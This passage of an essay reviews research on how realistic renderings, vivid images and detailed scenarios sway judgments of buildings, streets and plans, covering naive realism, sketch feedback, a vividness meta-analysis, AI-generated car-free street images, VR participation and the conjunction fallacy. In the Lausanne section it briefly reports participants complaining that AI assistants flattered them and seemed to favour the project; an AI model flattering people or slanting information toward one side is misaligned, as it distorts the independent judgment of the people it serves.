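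Extreme polish can even make people doubt an image. Places Journal's *Into the Uncanny Valley* describes a magazine advertisement for a Manhattan apartment with floor-to-ceiling windows and expensive furniture. Small print in the corner read, "This is an actual photograph." The essay suggests that the scene was so perfect that the advertisers feared nobody would believe it. When earlier architects commissioned watercolours, even naive viewers knew that the buildings were imagined. A viewer who can't tell a rendering from a photograph may doubt a real photograph as well as mistake a rendering for one.

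People in a picture may add to the impression of certainty. Architects insert figures to show scale and to suggest how people will use a space. The Places Journal essay compares these figures to a promise, because a scene of visitors already strolling through a lobby implies that someone is committed to building it. This is an interpretation rather than an experimental result, but a reviewer could test it cheaply by showing one group the image with the figures and another group the image without them, then asking both how likely the project is to be built.

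### Naive realism

People may also rely on a realistic image for a judgment that a plainer one would support better. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the title phrase to mean misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace it to the everyday feeling that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. If seeing worked that way, a designer would only have to present a realistic scene for viewers to take in everything correctly.

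Their evidence comes mostly from studies for the US Navy on displays of ships and aircraft. Users preferred small, realistic 3D icons to flat military symbols and expected the icons to help them. But they consistently did better with the flat symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Many real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons of them do too, whereas designers made the symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective also makes it hard to distinguish heading from change in altitude. In one example, two aircraft icons appear to be heading the same way, but one is flying level to the southeast while the other is descending to the east.

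These tasks had right answers, so the studies show errors as well as shifts. Users misread the displays and were wrong about which one would help them.

Perspective also makes distances hard to judge, and the Navy research on this applies fairly directly to pictures of streets and squares. In a perspective view of flat ground, an object's width in the picture is proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance from the viewer. Its depth, or length away from the viewer, is roughly proportional to 1/d². A paving slab one metre square therefore appears half as wide at 20 metres as at 10 metres, but only about a quarter as deep.

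Smallman and St. John found that people tend to assume that depth shrinks at the same rate as width. Someone who assumes this expects the far slab to look half as deep as the near one. When it looks only a quarter as deep, they conclude that it is about half a metre long. The error grows towards the back of the scene, so a large square could look considerably shallower than it is. A large sample of psychology students made the same mistake in 71% of their line drawings.

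People underestimate distances in real scenes too, so a rendering could achieve response equivalence and still mislead viewers about distance. It might make a square look exactly as deep as it will look to someone standing there, but an official who wants to know whether forty market stalls will fit needs a plan with dimensions.

The feeling of having seen everything can be just as unreliable. In other studies by Smallman and St. John, people monitoring a busy display detected changes at little better than chance in some conditions, even while actively watching, and were overconfident about their ability to spot them. A plain table of the changes improved response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses. A high-speed replay is more realistic than a table because it preserves the order of events, but people who used one did worse than people with no aid, since they missed new changes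 while watching old ones. Many participants and fellow researchers had expected the replay to help. A reviewer who compares a revised rendering with last month's version has a similar task, although these studies did not involve buildings.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers describing their own work, and the users needed quick, precise answers about a present situation. People choosing between designs for a park have more time and different questions. The preference for realism is far from universal. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012), undergraduates answered questions from weather maps with varying amounts of irrelevant information. The extra information made them slower and less accurate, and they favoured complex, more realistic-looking maps only about a third of the time.

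Experts had the same problem. In a further experiment, experienced meteorologists were as likely as undergraduates to prefer the realistic maps, and more likely to choose maps with extra weather variables. Like the undergraduates, they were slower and less accurate with complex maps than with simple ones. Hegarty and colleagues also tracked undergraduates' eyes and found that they looked more often at both the relevant and the irrelevant parts of the complex maps. This suggests that the added detail made the answer harder to find and also drew attention to the wrong places.

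The best map depends on what the reader needs to know. In *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, Hegarty (2011) describes a weather map redesigned for people who had to work out wind direction from air pressure. The designers muted the temperature colours and made the pressure systems stand out, and people answered faster and more accurately. The old map was presumably better for reading temperature. Stevens and Carlson likewise observe in *Is simpler always better?* that added detail sometimes helps people make spatial judgments and sometimes overloads them.

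The wish for realism can be reasonable. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that users may want realistic displays in case designers leave out information they need. Residents have the same reason to be wary of a simple diagram of a new road, which could omit the noise barrier. But a realistic image offers little protection against such omissions, as the missing tram lines and railings in the Sheffield renderings show.

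### Why people criticise sketches more freely

Designers who want useful comments on an early idea face a practical problem, because people tend to dislike rough drawings. Macomber and Yang collected 584 responses in an online survey, in which each person ranked four drawings of the same object from 1 (liked least) to 4 (liked most). Among the shaded drawings, the rough sketch always came last and the finished hand sketch always came first. The average ranks were as follows, with drawing times in brackets:

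| Object | Rough sketch | Finished hand sketch | CAD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1.54 (30 seconds) | 3.09 (1 min 40 s) | 2.75 (5 minutes) |
| Chair | 1.81 (1 minute) | 3.28 (5 minutes) | 3.01 (15 minutes) |
| Phone | 2.02 (1 minute) | 3.47 (7 minutes) | 2.11 (2 hours) |

Extra work did not always make a drawing more popular. The CAD image of the phone took two hours to make, but people liked it hardly more than the one-minute sketch. One student made all the drawings, though, so a more experienced CAD user might have done better. Macomber and Yang asked only which drawing people liked, not which they would trust or what they would change. A drawing people dislike may still produce the most useful comments.

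The German architects thought sketches had this advantage. They found the exact plot clearer and more comprehensible, but rated the pencil-style sketch as more likely than the other images to stimulate discussion and active changes. When Schumann and colleagues asked how they would change the design, 69% of the CAD users said they would draw directly on the sketch, but only 33% on the shaded image. The researchers suggest that viewers use their own experience to fill the gaps in a sketch, while a shaded image leaves few gaps.

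Architects draw for a living, so we may not learn much about clients from their answers. The hospital room experiment is more helpful because it measured potential users' responses. People who saw the sketchy pictures gave more elaborate feedback, made more suggestions and based their comments more on past experience. Animation made no difference to the quality of the feedback. The two groups understood the concept about equally well, so confusion does not seem to explain the longer comments on the sketches.

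This result is relevant to an old debate among product designers over low- and high-fidelity mockups. Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues summarise both sides. Van der Lelie argued that people tend to accept refined images as they are, which leaves little room for discussion, while sketches prompt comments and suggestions. Houde and Hill had earlier taken the other side, arguing that people unfamiliar with the idea may be unable to interpret a rough drawing, and that it may not seem real to them. Van Klaveren added that attractive materials show participants that the designer cares about their opinions.

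The hospital room experiment supports van der Lelie on feedback, but not the worry about comprehension. But a room with changing lights is fairly easy to understand, and sketches of an unfamiliar machine might well confuse people. In an experiment by Sellen and colleagues, which Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues also describe, people who saw a storyboard referred to themselves more often than people who saw a video of the same concept. The researchers thought storyboards helped people imagine themselves in the scene, but might also lead them to misunderstand it.

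Fidelity also has several components, and a mockup can be high in one and low in another. A model of a ticket machine may have perfect lettering but no working buttons. More recent definitions, including one by Sauer and Sonderegger, also consider how closely the test setting, the tasks and the users match real use. By that standard, a test of a fully working ticket machine is low-fidelity if engineers try the machine in a quiet office, because most passengers will use it in a noisy station with a train about to leave.

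### Predicting choices without finding faults

How something looks can affect how well people think it works. Macomber and Yang report that Kurosu, and later Tractinsky and colleagues, found that an interface's visual appeal influenced how usable people thought it was more strongly than its actual usability did. A reviewer who expects a handsome ticket machine to be easy to use may therefore be responding largely to its looks. The reviewer would have to watch people buy tickets to find out whether the machine is easy to use.

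Even so, people's responses to pictures can be a good guide to their preferences. Stamps's comparison of colour images with real places is strong evidence of this. The same may be true of product concepts. Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues report that Diefenbach and colleagues presented two product concepts as text alone, or as text with pictures, video or real interaction, and that the format did not affect people's overall evaluations. In Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues' own experiment, refined pictures made the hospital room no more appealing than sketches did, though an experiment with 48 people could easily have missed a small effect.

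A polished picture can discourage criticism and still help predict which option people will choose. Suppose a council uses pictures to survey residents on which of three park benches they prefer. If the polish makes all three look better by the same amount, the survey will still identify the favourite.

Critics often suggest changes that none of the options include. Perhaps none of the benches has armrests, which many older people need to stand up. Residents who see polished images may take the benches for existing products and just pick one. If they saw sketches, some of them might draw in the armrests. The survey of polished images would correctly show which bench people prefer, but the council would not learn that it could have offered a better one. Even if the survey correctly predicts what people will choose, they may not be happy with it later, since buyers sometimes like a feature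 in the shop but find it annoying at home.

The choice between sketches and polished images therefore depends partly on the stage of the project. Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues recommend sketches to designers who want feedback based on people's experience, and say refined images may be more helpful for getting definite judgments. A council that wanted both could show the sketches while the manufacturer can still add armrests, then show the polished images for the vote.

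## How far vivid images change support for a plan

People who review buildings, parks and policies often have to decide whether to go ahead at all, so it matters how much a vivid picture raises support. Even if a council correctly identifies the favourite from polished pictures of three benches, the pictures may persuade it to buy a bench it doesn't need. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with advertisements and health messages, and a few recent experiments have used plans for streets and parks.

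### The dispute over vividness

Nisbett and Ross expected vivid information to influence people more than dull information, because it holds attention and comes to mind more easily later. In a 1982 review of the experiments, Taylor and Thompson concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola). They thought the results were mixed mainly because researchers had made messages vivid in many different ways.

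They also suspected that laboratory experiments might hide a real effect. Participants know they are supposed to read the message, and nothing else competes for their attention. A planning notice on a lamppost competes with traffic, shop windows and phones, so people who would ignore a dull notice might read a vivid one.

Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested the idea that vividness makes messages more persuasive when people are free to ignore them. They presented messages on two social issues in a seemingly incidental way. People remembered less of the vivid messages and found them less persuasive, apparently because the colourful language and striking metaphors distracted people from the argument.

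Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, suggest why a vivid image can weaken an argument. One message in their study argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". A listener who pictures one on the next flight will probably want to hear about the threat, so the image works against the argument.

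To test this explanation, Smith and Shaffer gave 45 students one of three versions of a message about smoking, drinking and weight. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Students rated these two about equally vivid, but they recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version whose images fitted the argument, compared with 4.2 from each of the other two versions.

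Vivid details in a rendering probably help people remember those details, whether or not they matter to the decision. If a council wants comments on whether a new square will flood, a picture of rain running into a planted channel should help people remember the drainage, but an unrelated detail, such as a juggler in the foreground, will mostly help them remember the juggler instead.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) had earlier explained the mixed results differently in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*. They argued that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the available information is, and their experiments supported this. On that view, a more vivid picture of a tower could reduce neighbours' support if it mainly makes them think of the shade.

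Collins and colleagues proposed in 1988 that the persuasive effect of vividness might be an illusion. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, people judged vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. A councillor who calls a film about a new tram line "very persuasive" may be wrong about whether it will change any votes.

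### The average effect and its range

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. To compare results from different rating scales, they used a measure called d, which is the vivid group's average rating minus the dull group's, divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings spread around their average). If ratings of a plan have a standard deviation of 2 points and vivid pictures raise the average by 0.6 points, d is 0.3.

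The average effect size (d) was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions to act, which is between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). Even a small effect can decide a close vote. If half of voters would support a plan after reading a dull description, and their opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 would raise support to about 62%.

The true average effect is probably lower. When Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the average fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. An effect of 0.17 would raise support in the same example to only about 57%.

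They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving means and standard deviations, and most of those results would have pulled the average down. Of 57 eligible articles, they excluded 30 because they couldn't get the full text or the necessary data. They don't say how many of those 30 found no effect. If we added ten experiments with an effect of exactly zero to the 37 that measured attitudes, and weighted them all equally, the average would fall from 0.31 to about 0.24.

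Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Blondé and Girandola's plots of the studies were lopsided in a way that can indicate this, but a statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). They conclude that publication bias is unlikely, but the results are too close to the threshold to be very reassuring.

The effect also varied widely between experiments. For attitudes, about 74% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. We estimate from the published figures that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.3 and 0.9, and vividness reduces support in roughly one case in six. In three of their own experiments, Blondé and Girandola replaced a scientific diagram with a photograph, and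 the effects on attitudes were 0.54, 0.45 and −0.02. We therefore can't predict with much confidence what a particular picture will do from the average alone.

Blondé and Girandola looked for moderators, which are features that might explain the differences between studies. Effects on attitudes were larger in studies where people remembered more of the message, had more positive thoughts about it, or read about a positive topic, such as a product, rather than a negative one, such as a disease. The difference between positive and negative topics was considerable, at 0.41. This fits Kisielius and Sternthal's theory and suggests that a picture of an attractive new park may have a larger effect than the average across studies.

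Some of these comparisons rest on very few studies, including eight for memory and six for positive thoughts. Studies with better recall may also have differed in other ways. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment by Shedler and Manis in which photographs affected both the arguments people could recall and their judgments, but the change in recall did not explain the change in judgment. Across 31 studies, it made no difference whether the vivid details fitted the argument, although Smith and Shaffer's theory predicts that it would.

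About four-fifths of the participants were students, and nearly all the messages were about health or products. A student who reads an advertisement for a few minutes has much less at stake than a shopkeeper whose street may lose its parking, so we also need evidence from studies of plans.

### Pictures of car-free streets

In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about a hypothetical bill to invest more in public transport, improve sidewalks, and create dedicated bus and bike lanes on major roads. They worded the bill to be ambitious and antagonistic because real proposals like it often divide people.

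After reading each proposal, all the participants saw a photograph of a well-known American street as it looks today, such as Interstate 35 in Austin, Texas. One group then read a short description of how the street would change. A second group saw a simple cartoon of the change, and a third saw a photorealistic version of the same street, which the researchers had made with the image generator DALL-E 2. They did not tell participants that the images came from AI. Everyone then rated their support for the bill from 1 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support):

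| | Text | Cartoon | Photorealistic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Republicans | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The photorealistic images raised average support by one point compared with text, from just below the middle of the scale (5.5) to clearly above it. The effect size (d) was about 0.32, almost the same as Blondé and Girandola's average for attitudes.

Most of the one-point increase came from having a picture at all, since cartoons alone raised support by 0.6 points. Photorealistic images added another 0.4 points, a small effect (d of about 0.13). Given the size of the groups, the true difference between the two kinds of image could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points.

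Among Republicans, by contrast, the cartoons did not raise support, while the photorealistic images raised it by more than a point. About a third of Republicans who saw the photorealistic images said they would sign a petition for the bill, compared with 18% of those who read the text and 17% of those who saw the cartoons. Even so, Republicans who saw the photorealistic images still opposed the bill on average. Perhaps people who doubt a plan reconsider only when the street they are shown looks convincing, while people who already like the idea respond to any picture. But the three groups included only 257 Republicans, and not all the effects among Republicans were significant in a second study.

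The cartoons and the photorealistic images differed in more than realism. In their commentary *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the important feature was the colours, the composition, the people, the realism, the beauty of the images or the story they told. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they found the two sets about equally colourful. A cleaner test would compare each photorealistic image with a drawing that has the same layout, people and trees.

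Dubey and colleagues think the photorealistic images worked by helping people imagine the result. Their second study, with 1,600 recruits and a new set of images, partly supports this. People who saw the photorealistic images rated them 8.4 out of 10 for helping to imagine what the bill would do, while people who read the text rated it 7.0. Those who saw the images were also more likely to think the bill would improve their lives (6.0, against 5.2 with text). But the cartoons scored only 6.6 for helping people imagine the outcome, slightly less than the text, even though cartoons had raised support in the first study. Imagination may therefore explain the advantage of realism better than it explains the advantage of having any picture.

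The images showed only favourable outcomes. Nobody saw the street during two years of construction, a delivery driver with nowhere to stop, or an almost empty bus in an otherwise empty bus lane. The experiment therefore shows that realistic pictures of a good result raise support for a plan, but not that realistic pictures do so whatever they show. If Kisielius and Sternthal are right, equally realistic pictures of a bad result would lower support.

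We also can't tell from the ratings whether the higher support was more reasonable. The bill was imaginary, and the image generator could add trees and a tram to a street without anyone checking whether they would fit. But the images may have corrected a mistake if people who had spent their lives among highways had underestimated how pleasant a street with fewer cars could be.

### A ballot on a park in The Hague

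In The Hague, residents helped the municipality create three designs for a public park, and more than 1,300 people then voted on them in a neighbourhood ballot. In *Using Virtual Reality to Increase Civic Participation in Designing Public Spaces*, Van Leeuwen, Hermans and colleagues (2018) compared voters who had viewed the designs on paper plans or as realistic 360-degree images through headsets, on phones and tablets, or on computers.

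Headset users reported more engagement in the decision than people who used a computer at home or looked at paper plans. The headsets may not explain all of this difference, because people who vote at home may be less interested in the park to begin with. The team therefore ran a separate controlled experiment, described in *Effectiveness of Virtual Reality in Participatory Urban Planning* (2018). Headsets again produced more engagement than ordinary screens, as well as more vivid memories of the designs.

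According to a summary in *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), an immersive display seems to have made no difference to the outcome of a ballot in which 1,302 residents voted, or to people's confidence in their decision. The display helped people recall more, but not more accurately.

The result from The Hague is consistent with the American transport experiment. All three designs in The Hague had the same kind of images, so the headsets probably favoured none of them. In the American experiment, the pictures could help only the bill, because the only alternative was to leave the street as it was.

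### A street in Lausanne

Hausladen and colleagues also tested support for a single plan. They asked 200 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, to imagine living in a fictional city and vote on redesigning a street. The plan, based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, would add bike lanes, benches and greenery and remove parking spaces. The researchers modeled the street from a detailed drone scan of the city's old town.

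Half of the participants read text beside still images of the street before and after the redesign. The other half watched 360-degree videos at eye level, with recorded sound and a narrator who linked each fact to something visible. For example, the narrator pointed out new paving tiles and said the ground beneath 100 square metres of them could hold 2,000 litres of rain, or about ten bathtubs. Both groups received the same facts, so the experiment compared two kinds of depiction and had no group without pictures.

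The videos helped people remember the plan. When the researchers asked participants to write down everything they could recall, the video group wrote 22 words on average and the other group wrote 16. The video group also recalled more numbers correctly and explained more than twice as often why planting at several heights supports more species. Researchers can check these improvements in accuracy against the briefing.

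The videos also changed what people paid attention to. When writing about the part of the plan that concerned trees, people in the video group mentioned the lost parking less often and the environmental benefits more often. Parking had its own part of the briefing, where there was no such difference, so they had not necessarily forgotten about it. But someone who thinks of the trees and not the parking spaces they replace may find the plan easier to support.

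The vote could not show whether the video increased support for the redesign. The redesign won the approval of 97% of the video group and 95% of the text group. Given the group sizes, this means three people in the video group and five in the text group voted against it. Even if everyone in the video group had voted yes, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

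Support had almost no room to rise, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an effect of 0.31 would raise support from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only about 97.5%. We would therefore expect a small difference in Lausanne whether the videos had an average vividness effect or none.

In comments written after voting, 68% of the video group said something positive about the plan, compared with 53% of the text group. The videos may therefore have made people warmer towards the plan without changing their yes-or-no votes. But this was one of many comparisons, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.04), so it needs to be replicated.

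Between the briefing and the vote, all participants could also chat with two AI assistants, one that gave facts and one that encouraged reflection. Nearly everyone did. These conversations may have reduced any difference between the groups, or raised support in both. A few participants complained that the assistants flattered them, and some thought the assistants favoured the project.

We also can't infer from the high approval what the people of Lausanne thought. Comments under newspaper articles about the real project were mostly hostile. The commenters may not represent residents in general, but the paid participants don't either, because they lived in another country and would never have to look for parking on the street.

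Participants voted within the same session, whereas real voters may vote weeks after seeing a depiction, when vividness could matter more or less. Blondé and Girandola summarise an experiment by Reyes and colleagues in which vividness affected judgment only after a delay. But Hausladen and colleagues cite a study in which voters learned about ballot measures from a chatbot and a week later had lost what they gained.

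### What nobody can picture

The Lausanne briefing did not cover the project's cost or construction time. Hausladen and colleagues had modelled it on the city's consultation documents, which focused on the design and its expected benefits. They knew from pilot tests that people would ask about both cost and time, so they gave this information to the AI assistants.

Thirty-six percent of participants asked the factual assistant about the cost, and 15 percent asked how long the work would take. One asked whether taxes would go up. The figures were available to everyone, but most people voted without asking that assistant for them, nearly always in favour.

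A cost is easy to overlook in a depiction because it can't be seen. A street looks the same whether it costs two million francs or twenty million. No rendering of the Marble Arch Mound could have shown its rising cost. Maintenance, delays and the projects a council gives up to pay for the one depicted are just as hard to draw.

Vivid images can reduce the weight of things that are hard to picture, such as cost, at several points in a decision. The people who prepare a briefing may build it around the images and leave out anything without one. Viewers may then fail to notice the gap, because the street in the picture looks complete. Even if the briefing includes the cost, people may recall a number in a table less easily than a row of trees when they vote.

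The weight a resident gives each consequence can change the vote. Suppose a resident would value the new street at +3 and the extra tax at −4. If both get their full weight, the total is −1, and the resident should vote no. If the resident hardly thinks about the tax and gives it only half its weight, the total is 3 − 2 = +1, and the resident votes yes. That vote is wrong by the resident's own values, even though the resident has not misjudged the trees or the price.

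The Lausanne experiment supports only part of this account. It shows that a realistic briefing left out the cost and that many people did not ask about it. But the cost was missing from both the text and the pictures, so we can't attribute the omission to the pictures. Some people may not have asked because they didn't expect to pay for an imaginary street. To test whether pictures make people give less weight to cost, researchers would need to tell everyone the price, vary it, and show pictures to only half. Pictures would have this effect if a higher price reduced support less among the people who saw them.

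Vivid presentation doesn't always make a feature seem more important. The water-absorbing pavement was presented with the sound of a splash and the comparison with bathtubs, and participants often praised it. But when they ranked the six parts of the plan by importance, it tied for last. People can remember a feature well and still decide, perhaps correctly, that it doesn't matter much.

Overlooking what a picture doesn't show can also reduce support for a plan. A new sewer may prevent floods for decades, but a picture of the finished street shows only a manhole cover. If residents compare pictures of that sewer and a fountain, the fountain will probably look like the better choice.

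The bathtub comparison suggests a partial remedy. People who watched the videos were more likely to repeat such comparisons when they recalled the plan. A council could describe the cost in the same way, for example as a yearly sum for each household or as the number of bus drivers it would pay for. But this message would also be vivid, and opponents could choose a comparison that makes a modest cost sound enormous.

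### Separating persuasion from better judgment

Support for a plan can rise because people understand it better or because they have stopped thinking about its faults. Smith and Shaffer's method can help tell which has happened. In their second experiment, they gave 288 students a message arguing against publicising terrorist threats. Some read strong arguments and others read weak ones, such as the claim that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. Anyone who thinks about the arguments should agree more with the strong ones.

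With a plain message, strong arguments won 2.1 more points of agreement than weak ones on a scale from 1 to 9. The gap was 2.6 points when the message contained vivid images that fitted the argument, and 1.2 points when the images didn't fit. Images that didn't fit therefore seem to have distracted readers and made them worse at telling a good argument from a bad one. The effect appeared mainly among people who don't particularly enjoy thinking hard, and the improvement from fitting images was not statistically significant in the whole group.

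The same test would work for plans. Researchers could prepare a sound scheme for a street and another with a serious flaw, such as a bus lane too narrow for a bus, and depict each both plainly and vividly. The vivid version would be helping people judge if it raised support for the sound scheme but not the flawed one, and only persuading them if it raised support for both by the same amount. Dubey and colleagues studied only one bill, so they could not make this comparison.

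*Towards Perception-Oriented Digital Participation in Urban Planning* (Berkemeier, Hoffmann and Bullinger, 2026), a review of 52 studies, reports that people systematically underestimate the speed of vehicles in virtual environments, which helps explain why they take more risks when crossing a virtual street. The review did not assess the quality of each study. Still, because speed can be measured, the finding is evidence that virtual environments can make people's judgments less accurate, not just different. A resident who tries out a proposed crossing in a headset could approve it because the cars seem slower than they would on the real street.

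Overall support for a plan is harder to check, but researchers could study some of the many streets from which cities have already removed cars. They could take old photographs of such a street and present the change to people elsewhere in a text, a cartoon or a photorealistic image made without knowledge of the result. They could ask these people how much they would like the changed street, then compare the answers with those of people who use it now. If readers of the text underestimated how much users like the street and viewers of the realistic image came closer, the image would have corrected an error. If the viewers expected to like the street much more than its users do, the extra support would be a mistake, even though it would look the same as the extra support that Dubey and colleagues measured.

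## Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

A picture of a new tram line shows a single moment, while a written scenario also describes the steps leading up to it: the council approves the route, the government pays its share, the builders find nothing unexpected under the road, and so on until the trams are full. Each step makes the ending easier to believe, but it is also one more thing that has to happen for the whole story to come true.

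The rule that Repton's house and temple illustrated, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), applies to stories of any length. The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁ to Aₙ₋₁)

If the tram story has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, its probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. No step looks doubtful, yet the story will probably not come true as told. With twenty such steps, the probability would be about 12%. But a long story can still be likely. If each of the ten steps is 99% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 90% likely.

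A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has a 65% chance of failing, but it could fail in ten different ways, none of which makes a convincing story alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to see a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

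The 35% is the probability of this particular story. The trams might also fill up after a late grant or a change of route. If those other paths add 20 percentage points, full trams are 55% likely. So a reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the ending because the story leading to it is improbable.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put questions about the following year to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. A second pair of questions concerned American oil consumption, and 245 Canadian students had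 answered similar questions about a flood. The averages below are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating:

| Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes a flood and drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

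An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. But the forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability of the suspension alone.

No individual forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one version of a question. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, those who read the shorter question guessed too low. That would still be an error, since anyone estimating the chance of a diplomatic break should consider what might cause one. But a story can then correct an estimate that was too low as well as inflate one that was reasonable.

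Tversky and Kahneman think the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. They found a similar effect with crimes. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible conclusions by likelihood. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the conclusion added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. In their experience, a motive raises the judged probability of an act when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing people would have thought of.

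Added details make a story seem more likely when they fit with or help explain the rest of it, not simply because they make it longer. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% preferred the longer statement when it combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age. Details that clash can even make a combination seem less likely than either part, as it should. A tram scenario probably becomes only slightly more convincing if it mentions the colour of the seats, and much more so if it mentions a new housing estate at the end of the line, because the estate explains where the passengers come from.

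### Is it only a misunderstanding?

The best-known version of the problem concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

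Many critics doubt that these students made a mistake about probability. The students may have read "bank teller" as a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

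Another possible explanation is that people read "and" differently from how the rule uses it. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, point out that in everyday language it can express an order in time ("I went to the store and bought some whisky") or a cause ("Smile and the world smiles with you"), whereas in the rule it means only that both things are true. The Poland question seems especially open to a causal reading. Some forecasters may have estimated how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded, rather than how likely both events were. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a break 40% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4%, but a forecaster who misread the question this way would answer 40%. The average answer of 0.47% suggests that few forecasters did so. Tversky and Kahneman propose instead that the high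 conditional probability pulled the forecasters' estimates upwards.

People also commit the fallacy when the question doesn't use the words "and" or "probable". In one game, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one and can't appear without it. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its higher share of green looked more typical of the die.

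Another objection is that people reason well about groups of cases and badly only about single events. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer told people about 200 women who fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked about numbers of people. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the higher figure to the combination. That share fell to 25% when they asked how many out of 100 men, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

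Hertwig claimed that such wording eliminates the effect, and Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on a set of experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The results narrowed their disagreement but did not end it. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and neither result supported the idea that an ambiguous "and" was responsible.

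In *The conjunction fallacy*, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) checked how people understood "and" while answering questions like the one about Linda. Most read it as the logical rule requires, and those people still committed the fallacy. In *On the nature of the conjunction fallacy*, a review of the dispute, Moro (2009) also finds the case against misunderstanding as the main explanation stronger than the case for it.

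People do make this error, but how often depends heavily on the problem, the wording and the person. Only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made it on one direct version of the Linda question. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to provoke the error, and say their results don't show how common it is elsewhere. But their direct tests put the two statements side by side, which gives people a chance to notice that one includes the other. When separate groups each saw only one of the statements, statistical training made no difference. A reviewer reading a twenty-page scenario is usually in a similar position, because the one-line version isn't there to compare it with.

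### One event, several probabilities

Tversky later developed a broader explanation with Derek Koehler, called support theory. On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

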